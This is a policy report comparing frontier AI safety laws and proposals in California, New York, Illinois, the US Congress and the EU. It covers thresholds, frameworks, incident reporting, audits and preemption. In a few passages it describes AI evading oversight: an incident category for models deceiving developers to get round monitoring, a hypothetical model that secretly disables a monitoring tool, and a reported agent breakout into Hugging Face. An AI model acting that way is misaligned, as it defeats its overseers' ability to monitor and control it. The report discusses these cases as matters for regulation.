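Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. A company below the revenue line has to give only basic product information, such as the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions, plus its website and a way to contact it. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

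A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. These include how the company decides a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

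SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. For instance, a company has to describe how it tests whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, but the company decides which result would be too dangerous. Once it publishes its framework, it can be fined for not following it, which gives it some reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will test every model for 30 days" takes a legal risk that a rival avoids by writing "we will test our models appropriately". Companies must also justify changes to the framework publicly, but this discourages them from weakening their promises only because doing so could be embarrassing.

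The incident rules are narrower than they first appear. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

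A developer therefore doesn't have to report that a foreign spy copied a frontier model's weights unless somebody is hurt. The July version would have counted any unauthorized access. Only the fourth kind does not require actual harm, and it leaves the developer to judge what "materially" means.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

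The California Legislature's *SB 53* puts its whistleblower rules in a separate chapter of the labor code. They protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or has broken the law can report this to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If the employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. The chapter does not cover contractors, whom the legislature removed before the final vote, although the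 Future of Privacy Forum lists them as protected.

Only the Attorney General can sue for fines, which may reach $1 million per violation, and only large frontier developers can be fined. A smaller developer that ignores its reporting duties breaks the law, but this chapter sets no civil penalty for this. It can still be sued if it retaliates against a whistleblower. The fine alone would not deter the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $122 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals roughly twelve minutes of sales. Fines for repeated violations would add up, and a public finding that a company had misled the state about catastrophic risk could cost it far more in lost customers.

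Since a fixed definition of "frontier" becomes outdated quickly, the California Department of Technology must review all three definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass them.

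### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law than California's. In the version the legislature passed in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "large developer" by spending on compute instead of revenue. The term covered any developer that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. These developers could not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that.

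The 2025 text defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The second definition would have done little about companies that copy a leading model cheaply, although it appears aimed at them. The act's duties applied only to large developers, and a company whose one distilled model cost $6 million had not spent the required $100 million on frontier models. The definition would mainly have covered smaller models that a leading lab distills from its own large ones.

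Neither Tern nor Minim, the invented firms from the previous section, would have had a frontier model under New York's definition. Tern trained its model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $84 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used, below the $100 million threshold. Minim's model, which was trained on Tern's answers, would have been excluded for two separate reasons. Tern's model did not qualify, and Minim's own training run cost well under $1 million.

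Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. They agreed to replace the compute-cost test with a $500 million revenue test, lower the penalties and create an oversight office, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amending bill, S. 8828, became law on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

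The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with one that follows California's definitions almost word for word. The new article drops the distillation clause, so a distilled model now counts only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, like any other model. It also drops the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. Because it adopts California's four kinds of incident, developers no longer have to report stolen weights whenever the theft is evidence of increased risk.

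New York kept a few stricter provisions. A frontier developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* mentions only the $1 million cap.) But the New York law has no whistleblower chapter.

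The larger difference is that New York's act creates a dedicated regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements. California's agencies have no comparable power, so the two states' requirements could diverge again without another legislative vote.

Starting on January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer needs an up-to-date disclosure statement on file with the office before it can build, release or run a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A listed company names only holders of 50% or more. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore spared it most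 of this disclosure, while OpenAI would have to name Microsoft as long as OpenAI stays private. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office will publish the names of the companies that have filed, which will give New York a list of large frontier developers based on a legal test. Neither the summits nor the White House has produced one.

Large developers will also pay for the office. The department divides the office's costs among them in pro rata shares, but the act does not specify whether a share depends on revenue, the number of models or the number of companies. If the office cost $12 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1.5 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

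### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, repeats most of this. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whistleblower protection similar to California's, and registration with a shared fee, as in New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives July 6.

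A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. No other American law requires this. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

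The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and the audit itself. The auditor must also explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The audit does not test the safety of the models, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework should pass. It does address a gap in the other two laws, under which the state must rely largely on the company's own account of whether it kept its promises.

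Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to be available at first, because accounting firms lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers often lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Two California bills deal with outside checks more directly. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

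California and New York let a developer file equivalent federal incident reports instead of state ones, if the state has approved the federal rules. Illinois lets a developer follow approved federal rules instead of its entire act, but only if those rules require equivalent independent audits. No federal rules require such audits yet, and Congress could also override the state laws altogether.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
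|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report at release | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with the risk summaries machine-readable |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
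| Registration and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower chapter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together set a de facto national standard, because developers release their models nationwide. That seems right for the companies large enough to be covered, since writing one framework and meeting the shortest deadline everywhere takes less work than running three separate programs.

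### One developer's first year

Suppose Wicket, an AI company with offices in San Francisco and New York, earned $380 million in 2026. A publishing group with $200 million in revenue owns 60% of it. Wicket's largest model so far took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, so none of the three laws applies to it on January 1, 2027.

On February 1, Wicket starts training a new model in a data center near Chicago and plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That makes it a frontier developer the same day. It also counts as a large one because the publisher controls it and their combined revenue is $580 million. California and New York require it to publish a framework. Before the run began, it should also have filed disclosure statements in New York and Illinois naming the publisher and anyone else with a stake of at least 5%. In California and Illinois, it must tell its safety staff about their rights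 as whistleblowers. If the publisher had owned a 20% stake without controlling Wicket, Wicket would not have needed the framework or the filings.

In June, engineers using the unfinished model to write code discover that it has been switching off a monitoring tool and hiding this from them. At noon on June 10, Wicket's safety team concludes that this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Wicket must report this to New York and Illinois by noon on June 13, and to California by June 25. If it decided not to report, it would risk a fine of up to $1 million in each state, which together would be about 0.5% of the group's annual revenue.

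Wicket fixes the problem and releases the model in September. One document on its website can serve as the transparency report in all three states, as long as the risk summaries are also machine-readable for Illinois. In November, Wicket decides that its framework is too strict and drops one of the tests. It only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The auditor that Illinois requires from January 2028 would measure Wicket against the looser framework.

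### What has happened since SB 53 took effect

Established companies could easily meet the main requirement because most already had frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, and Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring protections against misbehavior by the model itself in such cases. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous, but said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe this one could. Whether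 OpenAI violated the law therefore depends on how to interpret the wording of its framework, which OpenAI can change.

A court could settle such a dispute only if the Attorney General sued. Latham & Watkins' July 2026 comparison of the three laws mentions no enforcement case, which is weak evidence that there had been none by then. Outsiders have little other evidence, because California exempts incident reports and whistleblower complaints from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must start publishing anonymized annual summaries on January 1, 2027.

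## What does the US federal government require, and what has Congress proposed?

In early December 2026, no federal statute required a frontier developer to test its models for catastrophic risk, publish a safety plan or report an incident. General federal laws on fraud, securities and exports apply to these companies, but the duties written specifically for them come from California, New York and Illinois. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts of the past year to override state AI laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no bill from the main bipartisan AI package had reached the House floor. On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy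 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of the safety bill's authors was still reworking that part of the package.

The executive branch relies on voluntary arrangements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, has begun signing agreements with developers to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May 2026 the administration was considering requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to Food and Drug Administration reviews, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The executive order that President Trump signed a few weeks later set up voluntary reviews, Roll Call reports.

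### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is one page long. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
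2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no penalties, puts no agency in charge and sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes wording that has the auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, a weak control that works as intended would probably pass both this audit and the Illinois one.

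The accord became somewhat more concrete on December 3, when officials met the signatories. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for their controls by December 31, 2026. They also committed to put minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. Four weeks is a short time to hire an auditor, especially since lawyers expect few to be qualified. But the deadline will allow outsiders to ask each company in January who its auditor is.

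It is unclear whether similar earlier promises to President Biden outlasted his presidency. After Trump's election in 2024, FedScoop asked 16 companies for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep their safety commitments, and only some explicitly said yes. The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

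### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The main attempt to write such a law began on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and pay a licensed auditor to check their compliance every six months. States would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. The main federal duties and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

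The draft covered so many subjects that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the members of Congress who wrote it split it up. On July 23 they introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited a breakout of that kind in a statement that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published with the bill, but much of the bill's content was already in the June draft, written before the breakout.

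The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier developer. It creates two higher tiers based on revenue and on "AI-related development expenditures", which include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A company must meet both the revenue and expenditure criteria to enter a higher tier, where it also has the duties of the tiers below.

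| | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | Any | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties added | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; registration and fee; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |
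| When they start | Model reports at once; the incident channel within 180 days | One year after enactment | One year after Commerce first licenses a verifier with room for clients |

The 36-month totals include affiliates and are recalculated on the first day of each month. The heavier duties can therefore apply to a fast-growing company partway through a year, whereas in California it would have to wait for a new calendar year. The definition of an affiliate looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, it covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which would leave out a parent that owns a developer directly.

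Some of the duties go further than the state laws. A developer would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. Every frontier developer, including small ones, could be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A violation lasting 100 days could cost $100 million, though a short one would still be cheap for the largest companies.

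A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas the state laws let each company decide how strict its framework should be. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

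### Who falls under each bill?

Two other proposals set different thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), another House bill from the same period, sets its threshold at more than $100 million in training compute and $500 million in revenue from the system. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would cover a developer with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

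OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue test for the top tier. Their spending very likely qualifies too, although OpenAI publishes no accounts that would confirm it. Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion within twelve months, and if only 15% of that went into developing models, its development spending would exceed $10 billion in that year alone.

Suppose a smaller lab, Sorrel, had revenue of $20 million in 2024, $90 million in 2025 and $250 million in 2026, for a 36-month total of $360 million. It spent $200 million, $500 million and $800 million on AI development in those years, for a total of $1.5 billion. It trained its best model with 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which cost about $91 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used.

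| Company | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very large | Very likely covered | Covered |
| Google | Very large | Probably covered; Gemini's revenue is not public | Covered |
| Anthropic | Very large | Very likely covered | Covered |
| Sorrel (invented) | Large | Not covered | Not covered, if the figures are annual |

The three tests give the same result for the famous companies, so the choice between them matters mostly for labs like Sorrel. The FRONTIER Act would require Sorrel to publish a framework and hire an auditor, while California would not, because of its $500 million revenue threshold.

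The FRONTIER Act also leaves a gap by requiring a lab to meet both tests. It treats a lab that has spent $3 billion of its investors' money but has no revenue as an ordinary frontier developer. Anthropic's draft would cover that lab because meeting either test is enough.

Revenue "from the system" is also hard to measure. Google builds Gemini into its search engine, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the advertising revenue comes from Gemini. The problem is worse if "the system" means a single model rather than a product line, because a new model has no revenue on the day it is released.

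### The licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act requires two kinds of outside check. The yearly audit for large developers checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Very large developers must also hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Neither the accord nor any of the three state laws requires outsiders to judge that.

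Under the bill's standard, a developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the size and likelihood of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $60 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance that it will contribute to a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes, and it would pass at any probability below 3%. Many people would find a 2% chance of such a disaster intolerable whatever the benefits. The bill does not specify whose benefits count or how to compare deaths with money.

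A verifier must report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The company has 14 days to say what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and seven days later the verifier gives a written opinion on whether that is adequate. The verification section does not itself require the company to carry out the recommendations. Commerce has not yet written the rules that are supposed to specify when corrective action becomes mandatory, and much of the system's strength depends on them.

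Commerce would license a verifier only if it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for its assessments. It would have to revoke the license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier's main reason to be careful would therefore be the threat of losing its license, but a verifier with only five or ten possible clients would also have a reason to keep them happy.

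The start date also depends on whether any organization qualifies for a license. If none does, the assessments never begin. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary act on a risk that exists today even if the harm might be years away, though a court might well give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

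The first step is a provisional order. The Secretary must normally let the developer respond and fix the problem beforehand, but can skip this if there is no time. If the developer receives an order on March 1, it has until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by April 10 at the latest. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on April 15, so a decision on April 10 leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

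Before a final order, courts can review the suspension only on constitutional grounds. A developer could thus lose about six weeks of sales of its main product based on one cabinet member's preliminary judgment. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., can review final orders and overturn any that are arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who violates an order faces fines of up to $10 million per violation, again counted daily, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is willful.

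The section would also protect developers. It would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would expire unless the Secretary kept justifying it, which would make it harder to turn an emergency into a permanent ban. An order could not recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

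### The campaign against state laws

Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether Congress or the states should write the rules. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also forbid the states to legislate on a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. Supporters of preempting state AI laws argue that companies cannot comply with dozens of different state laws and that startups would suffer most. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035.

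That estimate has very little to do with frontier safety. About $561 billion of it is tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. California's SB 53 was the only frontier safety law any state had enacted by then, and its heavier duties do not apply to startups.

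Congress has rejected preemption of state AI laws more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. House Republicans then failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill, as Semafor's *Debatable* reported. Some Republicans preferred a compromise, including Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who wanted a national minimum that states could exceed.

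On December 11, 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order, an objection that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, raised within days.

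The order has achieved little in court. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but in May The National Law Review found that Commerce's evaluation had stalled. In June, Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported that the White House had given no indication that it would sue a state over an AI law. That seems to overlook Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over a 2024 AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict, but no court has ruled on that theory either.

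The White House then asked Congress for the statute it needed in a framework dated March 20, 2026. The framework proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" and relied on existing agencies instead of a new AI regulator. The four-page document imposes no duties. Around the same time, House Republicans hoped to attach preemption to a package of child-safety bills. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* described the effort as a third attempt.

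Political pressure worked better in Utah. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, resembled California's law, with the same compute threshold, $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for incident reports. It also required child protection plans for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The bill passed a House committee with no opposing votes.

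On February 12 a White House office wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the letter with helping to stop it, which is plausible given the committee vote. But in June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

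The administration had said it would not target state laws protecting children, yet it opposed a bill that contained such protections and did not offer to amend it. It also had more influence over Republicans in Utah than over Democrats in New York or Illinois. New York finished rewriting its law six weeks after the letter, and Illinois passed one that requires an audit.

### What would happen to the state laws?

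The June draft drew heavy criticism for its freeze on state laws. In the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

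The FRONTIER Act's section 9 is narrower. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas. But the clause has no expiry date, unlike the freeze in the draft.

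The word "new" is ambiguous, and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. The sponsors evidently meant the clause to cover them, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

Timing is a bigger problem because Section 9 has no start date. It would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, a company could drop its California framework without breaking any law. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, asked Congress in a statement on Capitol Releases to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready.

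The FRONTIER Act would permanently end some companies' duties under state law. For example, California, New York and Illinois would all treat a developer as large if it had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, $600 million in annual revenue and $700 million of AI spending over three years. The Act would not, so that developer would no longer have to publish a framework anywhere. The Act's restriction on state incident-reporting rules is broader because it applies to any AI model. A state could not require reports about a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and federal law would not require them either.

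On November 19 Trahan released a new outline that would turn section 9 into floor preemption. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect the public better. The company in the example would keep its state duties, and Sorrel would gain federal ones. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

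Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, so it is unclear who would decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is clearly weaker than the federal bill's 72 hours. Illinois's audit requirement is harder to judge, because it and the federal one each cover some companies that the other doesn't. If courts compared whole laws, California might lose even the provisions that are stricter than the federal bill's. Comparing one provision at a time would avoid this, but it would leave companies with something close to the patchwork they complain about.

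### After the November elections

The elections of November 3 gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the next Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice. The House also has a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, so some kind of federal bill looks more likely than it did in the summer.

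The FRONTIER Act will expire if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. He had not signed on to Trahan's changes by December 1, and she may go ahead without him.

A bill with only Democratic votes would pass the House but fall four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and he has spent a year trying to weaken the state laws that a floor would protect. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. So Trahan needs Republican support, and the obvious concession is the stronger preemption she has just removed.

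Democrats may not rush to make that trade. They also won full control of six more state governments in November, and as long as Congress passes nothing, those states can write frontier AI laws as strict as they like. The companies that want a single national standard lose more from a delay than Democrats do.

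## Does the EU AI Act bind American and Chinese developers?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds both American and Chinese developers, because it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, regardless of its headquarters or revenue. In practice it affects American developers more. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell to European customers and have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. DeepSeek has not signed the code and gives its models away, and outsiders cannot tell whether its largest model has crossed the threshold for the Act's heavier duties.

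### How a foreign model comes under the Act

The EU AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU (Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*). The provider is normally the company that developed the model and offers it under its own name.

A developer needs to do very little to place a model on the EU market. The text of the Act that the Council of the European Union published in 2024 lists software libraries, downloads, physical copies and APIs (connections through which a customer's program sends requests to a model) as ways to do so. The list is in a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law that guides courts but creates no duties. A free model also counts if the developer supplies it as part of a commercial activity. So OpenAI places a model on the market when it sells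 API access to a firm in Lyon, and Alibaba does so when it lets the same firm download a Qwen model.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. That is a thousandth of the American threshold, and at the prices Heim and Koessler used it would cost about $70,000. The developer of such a model has four duties under Article 53:

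- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

### Systemic risk

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

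The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII to the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the training data, the model's autonomy and tools, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The designation power could cover Minim, the invented firm whose distilled model nearly matched the best models while using less than a fifth of the threshold compute. None of the three American state laws includes an equivalent power. The Commission can also raise or lower the compute threshold itself, whereas California would need a new statute to change its own.

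Systemic risk in the EU AI Act is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws. It includes major accidents, biological weapons and loss of control, but also disinformation and discrimination, and it does not require a minimum number of deaths.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. A lab that decides on March 1 to start a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations has until March 15 to notify the Commission, even if training will last until autumn. The lab may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, leaving out trade secrets.

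A non-European provider must appoint an authorized representative in the EU before offering its model there (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative gives the AI Office a contact in the EU, which matters most for distant providers, such as those in Hangzhou.

Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. The duty to mitigate goes further than California's SB 53, which mainly requires a company to follow its own framework, but the Act does not specify how much risk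 may remain.

### What protects small firms and open models?

Because the Act has no revenue test, small companies avoid its additional duties mainly by staying below the compute threshold. Most start-ups will do so and have only the four basic duties. The recitals also call for simpler and cheaper ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply, and they exclude from the duties people who develop or use models only for scientific research or outside their profession.

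Even with these protections, Tern, the hypothetical start-up with 60 employees and a leading model, would have to comply with all of Article 55 in the EU. In California, it would have only the lighter duties. The EU might allow Tern a simpler procedure, but Tern would still have to evaluate its model and reduce the risks.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source license, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, is exempt from the two documentation duties and does not need an authorized representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because published weights reveal very little about whose work was used to train the model.

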